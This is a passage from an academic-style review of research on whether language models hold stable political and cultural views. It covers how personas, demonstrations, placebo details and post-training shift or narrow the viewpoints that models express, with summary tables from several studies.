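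In *Navigating the digital spectrum*, Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) gave the Political Compass Test to eight models from Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 families. For each model, they sampled 300 combinations of language, instructions, option order, answer labels and other details, covering 14 languages. Lowering the temperature did not make the larger models' answers more consistent overall. Uncertainty within each prompt fell, but the results varied more between prompts.

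The same experiment shows that the answer format alone can easily make a model appear to have an ideology. A model that ignores the propositions and always picks the first option, "strongly disagree", scores 0 on the economic axis and 4.36 points toward the authoritarian end of the social axis. Debevc and colleagues therefore used four versions of the answer list, with the options and their labels each in normal or reversed order. A model that follows only position or label has an average score at the centre of the chart across the four versions.

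Most of the models did not end up there. For each proposition, the researchers checked whether the model's most likely answer pointed in the left-wing or libertarian direction, which would happen 50% of the time by chance.

| Model | Economic answers pointing left | Social answers pointing libertarian |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 50% | 50% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 56% | 57% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 61% | 65% |
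| Gemma 3 27B | 71% | 70% |
| Qwen 3 4B | 55% | 55% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 67% | 69% |

The smallest model's answers have no detectable connection to the propositions, although they place it near the centre of the chart. The larger models tend to lean one way, even when the wording, language or layout changes, but about three in ten of their most likely answers lean the other way.

Deliberate steering also moved models much further than incidental changes did. Switching languages often moved a model's position by about 0.5 to 0.8 points. On the economic axis, a Marxist persona moved Gemma 3 12B from its default of −2.73 to −7.42, and a laissez-faire persona moved it to +6.94. If the answers reflected only noise from the prompt, the two personas could not have produced such clearly separated positions.

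Other recent work points to partial stability. *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (2026) had models vote for or against real parliamentary motions. Rewording the prompt sometimes changed smaller models' votes, but GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini voted with high stability, and the overall political patterns held for every wording. In *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026), nine models took positions on 24 political issues, and the position stayed the same across all prompting methods for 118 of the 216 pairs of model and issue (55%).

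GPT-3.5 was stable on parliamentary motions but contradicted itself on more than a third of the Political Compass propositions, so stability depends on the task as well as the model. *Understanding the Impact of Linguistic Realization Choices on LLM Stance* (2026) cites research that used World Values Survey questions and found larger models generally more robust, though every model was still sensitive to paraphrasing and to the order of the answer options.

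### Adding real survey answers to the prompt

If answers are unstable because a bare question gives a model too little context, adding more might steady them. Haller, Vamvas and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs*, with a method they call questionnaire modelling. They used a questionnaire that Swiss political candidates had completed for a voting advice website, and kept the answers of the 192 who won seats in the national parliament.

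The prompt contains 60 policy questions with one politician's yes-or-no answers, followed by a new statement, such as "Someone who is not guilty has nothing to fear from state security measures." The model predicts that politician's answer. The researchers repeat this for every politician, average the predicted probability of "yes" and subtract the share of politicians who said yes. If the average prediction is 65% and the true share is 60%, the model has a bias of +5 points on that statement.

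They then reworded each of seven statements in 50 ways. The table shows the standard deviation of the bias across these wordings, in percentage points, for post-trained models.

| Model | No examples | Examples with random answers | Examples with real answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 23.3 | 16.5 | 16.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 25.7 | 17.4 | 14.5 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 30.1 | 19.9 | 11.5 |
| GPT-3.5 | 25.2 | 21.5 | 21.7 |

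For the largest Llama model, real answers reduced the variation by more than half. But random answers produced over half of that reduction, so much of the benefit came from showing the model what an answer should look like. For the smallest Llama model and GPT-3.5, real answers worked no better than random ones. The results also depended on the order of the examples, and the last example had a particularly strong influence.

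The largest Llama model clearly used the real answers, since it predicted 89% of the politicians' responses correctly, compared with 62% for always giving the majority answer. Its bias averaged only 5 points. Most of the models showed no consistent lean toward liberal or conservative positions, except GPT-3.5, which leaned mostly liberal. Ordinary voters would probably be harder to predict, because the views of members of parliament tend to follow party lines.

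Unlike a test of default answers, questionnaire modelling measures how far off a model's predictions are, on average, when the model is given a person's other opinions as examples. A model with a strongly left-wing default could still show no bias on this measure, because the examples override the default. A high bias score need not reflect a political leaning either. One small model, OLMo, had a large bias on every statement because it answered "no" to everything. Haller and colleagues accept that their method does not reveal an "inherent" bias, and they question whether a model has a single inherent bias.

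### Calling a model left-wing or Western

These findings limit what a general claim about a model's views can mean. The evidence supports saying that Gemma 3 27B's answers to the Political Compass Test lean left and libertarian on average, across 14 languages and hundreds of prompts. It does not show that the model will take the left-wing side on a particular proposition, or that its news summaries will lean the same way. Röttger and colleagues recommend making "local" claims, which name the setting, and using tests that resemble how people use models.

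A claim that a model is left-wing also needs a point of comparison. Debevc and colleagues note that the centre of the Political Compass is not the average position of any public, and that the test has hardly changed since 2001. A model could be left of centre on the chart but to the right of most people in some country. Questionnaire modelling avoids this problem by comparing the model with a defined group of people.

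The claim that models are Western by default has better support, since Tao and colleagues and Rigouts Terryn and Bulté found a similar lean with different methods. But "Western" covers many separate opinions. When Khan and colleagues grouped countries by only one or two of Hofstede's six dimensions, the match with groups based on all six was close to chance, both for real countries and for steered models. So a model that resembles Finland on religion and abortion may not resemble it on authority or saving money.

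Silicon samples don't depend on a stable default, but unstable steered answers are a serious problem for them. Adding synthetic respondents reduces random error, but not errors they all share. If listing "agree" first raises agreement by 8 points, a sample of 10,000 will have the same 8-point bias as a sample of 100. Researchers can vary the order, wording and answer format across the sample, which cancels some of these effects and shows how large they are.

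## Does the model infer a viewpoint from the prompt or copy its surface?

A prompt may steer a model's answers by giving it enough information to predict what a certain kind of person would say, or the model may only be reacting to the wording, for example by repeating an opinion or a "yes" from earlier in its context. The difference matters when someone asks the model about subjects the prompt doesn't mention, because the answers of a model that only repeats its prompt wouldn't show what that kind of person thinks about them.

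### Working out who is speaking

The opening of a text usually contains clues about its author, and a model that uses those clues will predict the rest more accurately. On the inference account, persona prompts and demonstrations steer a model by providing clues of the same kind. In symbols:

p(answer | question, context) = Σ p(answer | question, v) × p(v | context)

Here v is a viewpoint, and the sum covers every viewpoint the model can express. The last term is the weight on a viewpoint, given everything in the context. A prompt changes only these weights, not what the model predicts for any one kind of speaker.

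Demonstrations change the weights through Bayes' rule. Each viewpoint's new weight is its old weight times the probability that someone with that viewpoint would give the sample answer, rescaled so that the weights add up to 1. Suppose a model starts with a weight of 0.8 on a secular viewpoint and 0.2 on a religious one. Each demonstration is an answer that a secular speaker would give with probability 0.3 and a religious speaker with probability 0.7. The new statement is that parents should take their children to worship. The secular speaker would agree with probability 0.2 and the religious speaker with probability 0.9.

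| Demonstrations | Weight on the religious viewpoint | Agreement with the new statement |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 34% |
| 1 | 0.37 | 46% |
| 2 | 0.58 | 60% |
| 3 | 0.76 | 73% |
| 4 | 0.88 | 82% |
| 5 | 0.95 | 86% |

Agreement rises by 52 points even when no demonstration mentions worship. It rises fastest while the weights are fairly even, then levels off below the religious speaker's own rate of 90%.

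Choi and Li (2024), in *PICLe*, used this idea to choose demonstrations. A sample answer is strong evidence for a viewpoint if it is likely under that viewpoint and unlikely otherwise, so they scored each candidate statement x as

score(x) = log p(x | persona) − log p(x)

They estimated the first term with a copy of the model further trained on the persona's statements. For a persona interested in literature, a bland sentence such as "Books are an important part of my life" scores poorly because many people might say it. Longer, more specific statements, such as one about discussing what poems mean, score higher.

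Choi and Li tested 99 personas, including agreeableness and narcissism, by asking a model whether it would say various statements. Without demonstrations, the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama-2 gave the persona's answer 65.5% of the time. Three random demonstrations raised this to 79.7%, the three most similar to the question to 84.6%, and the three that their method scored highest to 88.1%. An instruction that only named the persona lowered the rate to 53.9%. Their method beat similarity by only 3.5 percentage points, which weakly supports the theory that inspired it.

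A closer test comes from Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*. They gave Llama 3.1 8B up to 128 demonstrations of personas such as a narcissist or a moral nihilist. The share of answers that matched the persona rose slowly at first, then quickly, then levelled off, as the inference account predicts. The evidence added up more slowly than Bayes' rule allows, however, so they used an equation of this form:

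log odds of the persona = starting log odds + k × N^(1−α)

N is the number of demonstrations, k is the strength of the evidence from one of them, and α is a discount. With α = 0, this is ordinary Bayesian updating. With α = 0.5, the five demonstrations in the example above would count as only √5, or about 2.2, demonstrations, and the weight on the religious viewpoint would reach 0.62 instead of 0.95. Some discount makes sense because five answers about religion partly repeat the same information.

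The fitted equation's predictions had a correlation of 0.98 with the model's answers on data that Bigelow and colleagues had held back. This is limited evidence for the equation because the held-back data came from the same personas and differed only in how strongly the researchers had adjusted the model's internal activity. An equation with several adjustable numbers can also fit most S-shaped curves. The more informative result is that adjusting the model's activity shifted the whole curve left or right, much as a different starting weight would.

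### Reacting to the words themselves

The competing explanation is that the model copies surface features of the prompt without inferring who is speaking. It might repeat words from its context, keep agreeing because earlier answers agreed, or choose "C" because the last three answers were "C". Models tend to give a higher probability to whatever has already appeared in their context, which researchers call contextual entrainment. Liu and Chu (2026), in *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*, describe an example from earlier research in which having "Paris is part of France" in the context makes "France" a much more likely answer when the model is asked which country Tokyo is in.

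Much of the evidence on steering fits both accounts. Choenni and Shutova's best demonstrations, for instance, resembled the question in both wording and subject. The accounts make different predictions in three situations.

| Situation | If the model infers a viewpoint | If it reacts to the surface |
|---|---|---|
| Every sample answer is "yes", but the right answer to the new question is "no" | It answers "no" | It answers "yes" |
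| The prompt adds an irrelevant detail, such as a house number | Its answers barely change | They may change as much as with a relevant detail |
| The new question is on another topic | Its answer changes if people's views on the two topics go together | Its answer changes little, or in no consistent direction |

The comparison works, and the inference account is relevant to representing people, only if the viewpoint v means a set of opinions that some group of people might hold. If v could also mean "a speaker who always picks C", the formula would describe pure copying perfectly well. Similarly loose definitions would let it cover the effects of the unrelated conversations and computer code that changed GPT-3.5's scores in Kovač and colleagues' experiments.

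### When every sample answer is "yes"

Choi and Li's data allow a direct test of whether models copy answers from the prompt. In one version of the experiment, they used only statements that the persona would endorse, so the answer to all three demonstrations was "yes". The correct answer to half of the test questions was still "no". A model that copied "yes" every time would have scored 50%, but Llama-2 scored between 87% and 93%, depending on how Choi and Li chose the statements.

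This rules out simple answer copying for that model and task, but it doesn't show that the model inferred a whole personality. After three endorsements of kindness, it could reject "I treat people coldly" simply because that statement contradicts them.

The wording still seems to have mattered. Random demonstrations scored 91.5% when all of them were statements the persona endorses, but only 79.7% when some were statements the persona rejects, paired with "no". A rejected statement should also be useful evidence about a speaker, but it puts an opinion the persona doesn't hold into the context, which could make that opinion more likely despite the "no".

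### House numbers, planets and programming languages

Medical researchers compare a drug with a placebo because patients may improve after any treatment. Mukherjee, Adilazuarda and colleagues (2024) applied the same reasoning to prompts in *Cultural Conditioning or Placebo?*. Their prompts described a person by one of four cultural cues (country, name, favourite food or a word for a relative) or one of five placebos (disease, hobby, favourite programming language, favourite planet or house number). Each of these nine cues had 30 versions, so a prompt might mention Japan, sushi, Saturn or house number 44.

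The models then answered 50 questions from each of four datasets. Answers should depend on culture in the two datasets on etiquette and culture-dependent reasoning, but not in the two on school and college science and everyday morality. Every prompt had five wordings, bringing the total to 270,000 answers per model. For each question, the researchers measured how much the chosen options varied across the 30 versions of a cue.

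If the models were responding to culture, cultural cues on cultural questions should have produced the most variation. Only GPT-4 came close to this pattern. Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and GPT-3.5 Turbo varied about as much with placebos as with cultural cues. Naming a country changed up to 15 of Llama's 50 science answers, although the correct answers are the same everywhere. Cues that pointed to the same place also had different effects, with mentions of India changing seven of those answers and mentions of biryani changing 14.

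The models' explanations show how an irrelevant detail can affect an answer. One question was whether it was acceptable to pick a neighbour's prized roses out of admiration. When the prompt described someone learning the programming language Groovy, Llama called the statement acceptable because it was grammatically correct. When the prompt described someone learning Java, Llama treated the question as a moral one and said that picking the roses was not acceptable.

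These changes show that a prompt can change many answers without conveying a viewpoint, though the model is not strictly copying, since it never answers "Saturn". In the published version of the paper, Mukherjee and colleagues doubt cultural prompting only for models whose answers arbitrary cues can easily change. They also found that some of the supposedly neutral questions depend on culture, so a model that correctly varied its answers to them would look less stable than it is.

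Their measure captures sensitivity but not steerability, so naming a country could still shift answers more consistently than giving a house number does. *Which Demographics do LLMs Default to During Annotation?* (2024) reports a difference of this kind for GPT-4o and Claude on two rating tasks. Placebo details changed the ratings substantially, sometimes more than demographic details did. But the changes from demographic details were more systematic, and no particular placebo detail had a notable effect of its own.

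### More change without more accuracy

In *Sensitivity, Performance, Robustness*, Beck, Schuff and colleagues (2023) looked at whether the changes a persona causes make answers more accurate. They had 17 models label texts for toxicity, hate speech, sentiment or the author's stance. Some prompts asked how a person of a given gender, race, age, education and political affiliation would label the text.

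In the most extreme cases, adding these profiles changed more than 80% of a model's labels. But rewording the instruction while keeping the same profile also changed up to 35%. None of the changes the profiles caused occurred in all 17 models. Within a model, switching the profile from male to female made little difference, and the choice of model affected the labels much more.

Beck and colleagues had profiles of the people who labelled the texts in two datasets. Giving the two best models a labeller's profile raised their accuracy at predicting that person's labels by one to four percentage points, but accuracy stayed below 50%. Across models and datasets, larger changes in predictions were not associated with larger gains in accuracy.

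Labelling a text differs from giving an opinion, and people's demographics may not predict their labels very well. The experiment also had no placebo profile, so some of the changes could come from the extra text alone.

### Unrelated opinions and a model's own answers

Liu and Chu studied contextual entrainment using 135 two-sided questions from the World Values Survey. For each question, GPT-5.4 wrote a supporting and an opposing statement. The researchers then put a statement written for one question before a different question. For example, a comment about not wanting immigrants as neighbours might come before a question about the importance of family.

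The table shows how often a model's answer stayed on the same side as its answer to the question alone. The figures are averages over six models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, three base and three post-trained.

| Text before the question | Answers that stayed supporting | Answers that stayed opposing |
|---|---|---|
| Supporting statement about another question | 82.1% | 54.9% |
| Opposing statement about another question | 73.4% | 63.6% |
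| The model's own earlier answer | 94.4% | 79.1% |

Statements on the opposite side changed answers most often, as we would expect if models copy polarity. Among answers that had been supporting, 27% changed sides after an opposing statement, but 18% also did after a supporting one. Most of the changes therefore seem to come from having an opinion in the context, whichever side it takes.

Even putting a model's own earlier answer to the same question in the prompt changed some of its opinions. Neither copying the answer nor inferring a viewpoint from it explains this, since both would keep the opinion the same. Much of the effect came from the post-trained version of Gemma 2 9B, which kept only 53% of its opposing answers, while the three base models kept about 99% of their supporting ones. The scoring may also have contributed. Software classified each answer by whether it more closely resembled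 the supporting or the opposing statement, so a small change in wording could switch the classification of a lukewarm answer.

Liu and Chu also measured the probability of whole sentences in models of different sizes. A supporting statement in the context made each of its own tokens, on average, about 50 times more likely to appear again in the smallest Qwen3 model and about 29 times more likely in the largest, which has 32 billion weights. The same statement had a much smaller effect on a supporting answer to the actual question, making it about 6% more likely per token in the smallest model and 31% in the largest. Larger models were thus less likely to repeat the statement, but it influenced their other answers more. This influence does not necessarily show that the models inferred a viewpoint, because an opinion in the context made both supporting and opposing statements more likely. The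 models may partly have been picking up the style of someone who states opinions.

### One-sided arguments

Arguments help test this because they contain reasons as well as words to copy. In *Can One-sided Arguments Lead to Response Change in Large Language Models?*, Cisneros-Velarde (2026) assembled 132 one-sentence arguments on 30 disputed historical, political and religious topics. Five models answered a question about each topic 50 times, first with no arguments and then after three to seven arguments for one side. The prompts presented the arguments either in a paragraph or as a conversation in which the model had already agreed with each one.

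The table shows the percentage of topics on which a model's majority answer was "I agree" when the prompt asked the question directly.

| Model | No arguments | Arguments in a conversation | Arguments in a list |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 3.3% | 56.7% | 40.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.3% | 43.3% | 46.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.3% | 30.0% | 16.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 3.3% | 16.7% | 56.7% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.0% | 40.0% | 10.0% |

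The conversation worked better than the list for three of the five models, but it should have done so for all five if models mostly copied earlier answers. When the answer options were "yes" and "no", gpt-oss-120b answered "yes" on 60.0% of topics after a list but on only 16.7% after a conversation in which it had supposedly kept answering "yes". In one format, the prompt stated a view and asked the model to confirm it with "yes" or "no". The replies were almost all neutral, and the arguments had practically no effect.

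Cisneros-Velarde then swapped the arguments between topics. This kept the one-sided tone and the record of agreement but made the arguments irrelevant to the topic. For Llama 3.3 70B, with the arguments in a list, the swap eliminated the increase in agreement, so the increase must have come from the arguments' content.

The results were less clear for Gemma 3 4B, the smallest model. It agreed on none of the topics at the start and on 40% after a conversation with the right arguments. It still agreed on about 17% when the arguments came from a different class of topic, such as religious arguments before a political question. When they came from another topic in the same class, agreement didn't fall. A small model may well repeat "I agree" after a string of agreements. But when the prompt asked Gemma to confirm a view instead, swapping the arguments removed most of the increase.

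Even a clean result here does not prove that a model has inferred a viewpoint. The arguments state a position on the same question the model has to answer, so the model can restate that position without inferring who would hold it.

### Carrying a view over to another topic

The result hardest to explain as surface copying comes from *Beyond Demographics* (Chuang, Nirunwiroj et al., 2024). The researchers used a human survey to find which opinions tend to go together, and sorted 64 topics into nine separate groups. They then gave a model an opinion on one topic and compared the model's answers on the other topics with those of real people.

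Demographic details alone did not bring the model's answers into line with human ones. Adding a single opinion greatly improved the match on topics in the same group, but not on topics in other groups. This is the expected result if the model infers a viewpoint, because an opinion in the prompt should then mainly change its answers about beliefs that people with that opinion usually hold. A general tendency to agree would have affected all nine groups of topics.

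Topics in the same group may also share vocabulary, so copying could play some part. A stricter test would use pairs of topics that have similar wording but unrelated opinions, and pairs that have related opinions but little wording in common. The result of Chuang and colleagues also suggests that a few demonstrations have limited use, because a model that has seen someone's views on one subject may have no useful information about their views on most others.

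### How much of a shift each account explains

No experiment has measured how much of a single shift comes from inference and how much from surface effects. The evidence supports a rough estimate, which depends on whether one counts all the answers that change or only the overall movement toward the intended viewpoint.

In an invented example, naming Egypt in a prompt changes 40 answers out of 100, with 25 moving toward Egyptian opinion and 15 moving away. Mentioning a house number, as a placebo, changes 30 answers, 15 in each direction. Surface effects would then explain most of the changes from naming Egypt, but none of the net shift of 10 answers toward Egyptian opinion.

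In small or older models, irrelevant text probably accounts for more than half of the individual answers that change. Placebos changed answers about as much as cultural cues did in three of the four models that Mukherjee and colleagues tested, but GPT-4 was much less sensitive to placebos. In Liu and Chu's experiment, most of the reversals did not depend on which side the added statement took. The best chatbots are now far more capable than any model in these tests and may be more stable still, but that needs to be tested with placebos.

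The meaning of the prompt explains most of the movement in the intended direction. This is clearest for prompts that only name a country, because they contain no opinions to copy. To come as close to the Jordanian average as it did in Tao and colleagues' test, GPT-4o must have used something it had learned about Jordanians, whether from their own writing or from other people's stereotypes of them. Models could copy more from demonstrations, and still more from long conversations.

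*Disentangling Interaction and Bias Effects in Opinion Dynamics of Large Language Models* (Brockers, Ehrlich and Priesemann, 2025) comes closest to measuring each influence separately, though in conversations and not survey prompts. Brockers and colleagues assigned opinions to two copies of a model, had them debate 12 statements for five rounds and tracked how their opinions changed. They also asked about the negated version of each statement, which let them separate a real opinion from a habit of agreeing. For most of the six models, the strongest influence was a pull back toward the model's default opinion, followed by the other copy's opinion. The habit of agreeing and the tendency to stay close to the first opinion in the conversation usually mattered less, although their size varied a lot between models. Some of the other copy's influence may come from repeating its words, so the measured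 surface effects are probably a minimum.

Liu and Chu's work suggests a more direct way to measure how much of the steering comes from copying and how much from inference. They found that a small set of attention heads, the parts of a model that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, does much of the copying. Switching off 2% to 4% of the heads roughly halved contextual entrainment on factual questions and barely reduced accuracy, while switching off the same number at random had almost no effect on entrainment. Researchers could switch off the same heads and repeat a steering experiment that uses demonstrations. If the answers still moved most of the way toward the target group, copying could not be the main cause.

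## Which viewpoints are harder to reach, and does training cause it?

A model may be good at inferring viewpoints from prompts in general but still express some much more readily than others. A silicon sample would then misrepresent certain groups, however carefully a researcher wrote the personas. The model may lack the information to express a view, or its developers may have trained it to favour other views. More detail in the prompt could supply that information but might do little to counter the effects of such training.

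### Two hundred thousand personas

*Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues, 2025) looked for such gaps using 200,000 short descriptions of imaginary people from PersonaHub, a public collection. One describes a Sri Lankan athletics coach, another a French filmmaker interested in cultural diplomacy. Seven open-weight models answered the Political Compass Test as each person three times, first with the description alone, then with the label "left-libertarian" added, and then with "right-authoritarian" instead. The test measures ideology only crudely, but it can show which way a label moves a model.

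The table shows how much of the chart each model's personas covered without a label, and how far each label moved the average persona. Positive numbers mean a shift right on the economic axis or toward the authoritarian end of the social axis. Both axes run from −10 to 10.

| Model | Chart occupied, no label | "Left-libertarian": economic, social | "Right-authoritarian": economic, social |
|---|---|---|---|
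| Qwen2.5 7B | 14% | +2.83, −0.40 | +1.59, +1.36 |
| Zephyr 7B | 17% | +1.12, −1.09 | +1.82, +1.83 |
| Mistral 7B | 26% | +0.68, −1.25 | +1.42, +2.66 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 35% | −0.74, −0.95 | +4.52, +3.71 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 37% | −1.77, −2.35 | +5.55, +6.88 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 46% | −0.90, −1.89 | +5.20, +6.87 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 49% | −1.02, −1.90 | +4.67, +7.18 |

Without a label, most personas landed in the libertarian-left quarter of the chart in every model. Larger models' personas covered more of the chart, but their average distance from the middle of the cluster didn't necessarily grow. It was 1.45 points for Llama 3.1 70B and 1.52 for the 8B version. The extra coverage therefore seems to come from a minority of personas far from the rest. The authoritarian-left quarter was the emptiest in all three large models. Their personas covered 21% to 38% of it, compared with 56% to 62% of the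 libertarian-left quarter.

Personas with related interests tended to shift in the same direction. Those connected with history answered further left on economics than a model's average persona, and those connected with business answered further right. These differences may not come only from what the models associate with an occupation, because some descriptions mention politics directly, such as one of a socialist historian from Oxford.

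The right-authoritarian label moved every model in the intended direction on both axes. The left-libertarian label had a smaller effect in most cases, and it moved three of the four small models to the right on economics. It moved Qwen2.5 7B further right than the right-authoritarian label did. The word "libertarian" may explain these rightward moves, because in American politics it usually refers to supporters of free markets, and a small model could respond to that meaning rather than to "left". In Mistral 7B, the left-libertarian label moved the average position by 1.4 points, while rephrasing the instructions moved it by about 1.6.

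Part of the left-right asymmetry arises because a model that starts on the left can't move as far left as it can right. In the experiment by Debevc and colleagues, the laissez-faire persona moved Gemma 3 12B about twice as far as the Marxist one did, but the two moves covered similar shares of the distance available in each direction, 76% and 65% respectively. A view far from a model's default is not necessarily hard to reach, and the large models in the table moved readily toward the corner opposite their own.

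### Labels, descriptions and an awkward combination

Debevc and colleagues also compared short persona prompts, which only named a political position, with long ones, which described the persona's economic and social principles in several sentences. The long prompts usually moved the larger models further toward the ends of the economic axis, but prompt length made no difference in models with fewer than 8 billion weights.

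A description of an ideology should have helped small models most if they only lacked knowledge of it, but it didn't. Debevc and colleagues suggest that small models cannot combine a long description with each new proposition. The gain in larger models is also ambiguous, because a paragraph about someone's economic principles nearly gives the answers to the economic propositions.

Nearly every model did poorly on one combination. The next table shows the share of Gemma 3 27B's answers that pointed in the direction the persona called for, with the default share in brackets. A model that ignored the propositions would score 50%.

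| Persona | Economic answers in the requested direction | Social answers in the requested direction |
|---|---|---|
| Libertarian left | 84% (71%) | 94% (70%) |
| Libertarian right | 85% (29%) | 70% (70%) |
| Authoritarian left | 89% (71%) | 53% (30%) |
| Authoritarian right | 77% (29%) | 81% (30%) |

With the authoritarian-left persona, 74% of economic answers leaned left but only 48% of social answers leaned authoritarian, averaged over the seven models larger than 1B. Debevc and colleagues compare the second figure with the 50% expected by chance and conclude that the persona usually fails on social questions. But the persona did have an effect relative to the default in Gemma 3 27B, where it raised the share of authoritarian answers from 30% to 53%. The authoritarian-right persona raised that share to 81%, so the model could give authoritarian answers but gave far fewer when the persona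 was also left-wing.

Some of the apparent errors may be accurate portrayals. When playing an authoritarian leftist, Gemma 3 27B rejected a statement about racial superiority by appealing to socialist equality. The test counts that rejection as a libertarian answer, but a real authoritarian socialist might well say the same. Without survey answers from such people, we can't tell how much of the problem lies in the model and how much in the questionnaire. The models almost never refused to answer. When Debevc and colleagues had them explain their answers in free text, typical refusal phrases appeared in only 0.04% of the authoritarian-left explanations on social propositions.

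Prompting for a centrist viewpoint made answers milder but hardly more balanced. The share of "strongly agree" and "strongly disagree" answers from Gemma 3 27B fell from about 60% to below 30%. But 64% of its economic answers still leaned left, compared with 71% by default, and the libertarian share of its social answers hardly changed.

### Traits that seldom go together

A model might struggle to simulate authoritarian leftists because it has learned from its training text that the two traits seldom go together. Liu, Diab and Fried (2024) tested this idea more generally in *Evaluating Large Language Model Biases in Persona-Steered Generation*. They call a persona "incongruous" if belonging to its group makes its opinion less likely in Pew survey data, as with a political liberal who supports higher military spending. Such people are common. Among Americans who call themselves liberal or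 conservative, 44.5% hold at least one of the ten beliefs most strongly associated with the other side.

Each persona combined a group with an opinion. The researchers used 60 opinions on politics, race and gender, and had seven models write statements that each persona would agree with. GPT-4 then judged whether each statement supported the persona's opinion or the opposite one. Its judgements closely matched human judgements on a sample of 1,200 statements.

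| Subject | Opinion only | Group that tends to hold the opinion | Group that tends not to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 91.6% | 92.5% | 75.9% |
| Race | 89.3% | 89.1% | 81.2% |
| Gender | 83.8% | 82.8% | 78.1% |

The average gap between the last two columns is 9.7 percentage points, even though the prompt stated the persona's opinion. Adding a group that usually shares the opinion made almost no difference, but adding one that usually rejects it led the models to argue for the wrong side in nearly a quarter of political statements. A silicon sample built from such personas would therefore understate how many people disagree with their own group.

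Liu and colleagues also compared models with different kinds of post-training. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to reproduce example responses. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a reward model to predict which of two responses people prefer, then trains the language model to write responses that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model on the same kind of preferences without a separate reward model. Among models built on Llama 2, statements supported the requested opinion 81.1% of the time after SFT, 87.8% after DPO and 90.3% after RLHF.

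Models with more elaborate post-training were easier to steer. RLHF improved steering more for opinions associated with liberals and women than for those associated with conservatives and men. The statements also became more alike. GPT-3.5 followed the personas most reliably of the seven models and wrote the least varied statements.

A model's default answers barely predicted which opinions it would argue for less reliably. When Liu and colleagues gave the models the original survey questions, the side a model chose was the side it argued for more reliably in only 51.5% of cases. Measuring a model's default therefore doesn't show whether it can express other views.

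### Training a model toward one side

Unlike the experiments above, *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) changed a model's training while keeping everything else the same. It used 2,953 questions about everyday decisions, each with two reasonable courses of action that reflect opposite ends of one of Hofstede's six cultural dimensions. One question asks whether to plan a trip in detail or leave the itinerary open, which depends on how comfortable someone is with uncertainty. Another asks whether to defend one's own view against a team leader or defer to the leader's experience.

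For each dimension, the researchers trained a separate copy of the model toward each end, which gave 12 training runs per model. They used SFT on GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4, DPO on GPT-4.1 mini, and RLHF on Llama 3.1. They held out 1,536 questions for testing, including every question about work or family, to see whether the effects carried over to new subjects.

The tests separate two effects of training. In default collapse, a model almost always takes the trained side when the prompt names no viewpoint. In steerability loss, it also fails to take the other side when the prompt describes that side's principle and tells it to answer accordingly. A question counts as steerable only if the model takes each side when instructed to.

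A further test checks whether the model can tell which answer fits a view without having to adopt that view. The prompt describes one end of the dimension and asks which of the two actions expresses it, and the model passes only if it is right for both ends. If it passes but ignores the instruction to take the other side, it is declining to give an answer it can recognize. If it fails at both, Dierking and colleagues conclude that it is unable to follow the instruction.

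The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 with SFT. The last column, explained below, shows the effect of a repair. For the free-text scores, another model, GPT-5.6-Luna, rated written answers from 1 to 7, where 4 is neutral.

| Measure | Before training | After one-sided training | After recognition training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default choices on the trained side | 50% | 100% | 90% |
| Questions steerable in both directions | 88% | 0.9% | 95% |
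| Questions recognised for both ends | 76% | 11% | 94% |
| Free text, default: agreement with the trained side | 4.00 | 6.09 | 5.44 |
| Free text, told to take the other side: agreement with that side | 6.28 | 5.12 | 6.63 |

The first figure is 50% because the average covers training toward both ends of every dimension. The losses were just as large for questions about work and family, which the training did not cover. Steerability had fallen from 88% to 27% after only 48 training steps.

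### Lost knowledge or a habit of answering?

Where steering failed, the model mostly also failed to recognise the right answer, so Dierking and colleagues attribute most of the steerability loss to "can't". On a smaller set of questions, the model recognised the right answer but still chose the other one, which fits "won't". Failing to recognise an answer doesn't necessarily mean the model lost its understanding of the opposing view.

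A model that guessed at random would pass the recognition test on 25% of questions, since it has to be right about both ends of the dimension. Llama 3.1 passed on 11%. Scoring below chance suggests a consistent bias toward one side rather than a lack of knowledge. A model that always picked the trained side, regardless of the prompt, would be right about one end and wrong about the other on every question, so it would score zero.

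The free-text answers support this reading. Near the end of training, the models chose the trained option on almost every question, whichever of the two instructions they were given. When they wrote answers without being shown the options, they still leaned toward the opposite side when prompted to, though less strongly than before. Much of the viewpoint that seemed lost was therefore still available, but the models didn't use it in the multiple-choice format.

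Recognition was also an imperfect guide to steerability before any training. Llama 3.1 could follow both instructions on more questions than it could recognise. The difference was much larger in a second experiment, with 719 political questions on which very liberal Democrats and very conservative Republicans gave opposite majority answers. The untrained model recognised each group's answer on 13% of the questions it was tested on, but could answer as either group on 46%. After one-sided training, steerability fell to 31% while recognition rose to 33%. If steering failed because recognition was lost, recognition should have fallen too.

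The opposing views could still be recovered. Dierking and colleagues further trained the Llama models that had lost their steerability, using only recognition questions. Steerability recovered to 95%, higher than before the one-sided training, while the default stayed on the trained side for 90% of questions. On the political questions, steerability rose to 66%, also above its starting level. A developer could therefore give a model a firm default without making other views unavailable.

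It is less clear why the repair works. Dierking and colleagues point out that the recognition and steering prompts have similar wording, so practice on one may carry over to the other. The trained side was also the right answer in only half of the recognition exercises, which would break a habit of always choosing it. Training on unrelated multiple-choice questions, with an instruction that determines the right answer, would help separate these explanations. If this restored steerability equally well, the repair would not depend on recognising values.

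### How a small preference becomes a large one

RLHF rewards a model for high-scoring answers and penalises it for moving away from the model it started as. The best possible compromise between the two has a simple form:

p_new(answer | prompt) ∝ p_old(answer | prompt) × exp(β × reward)

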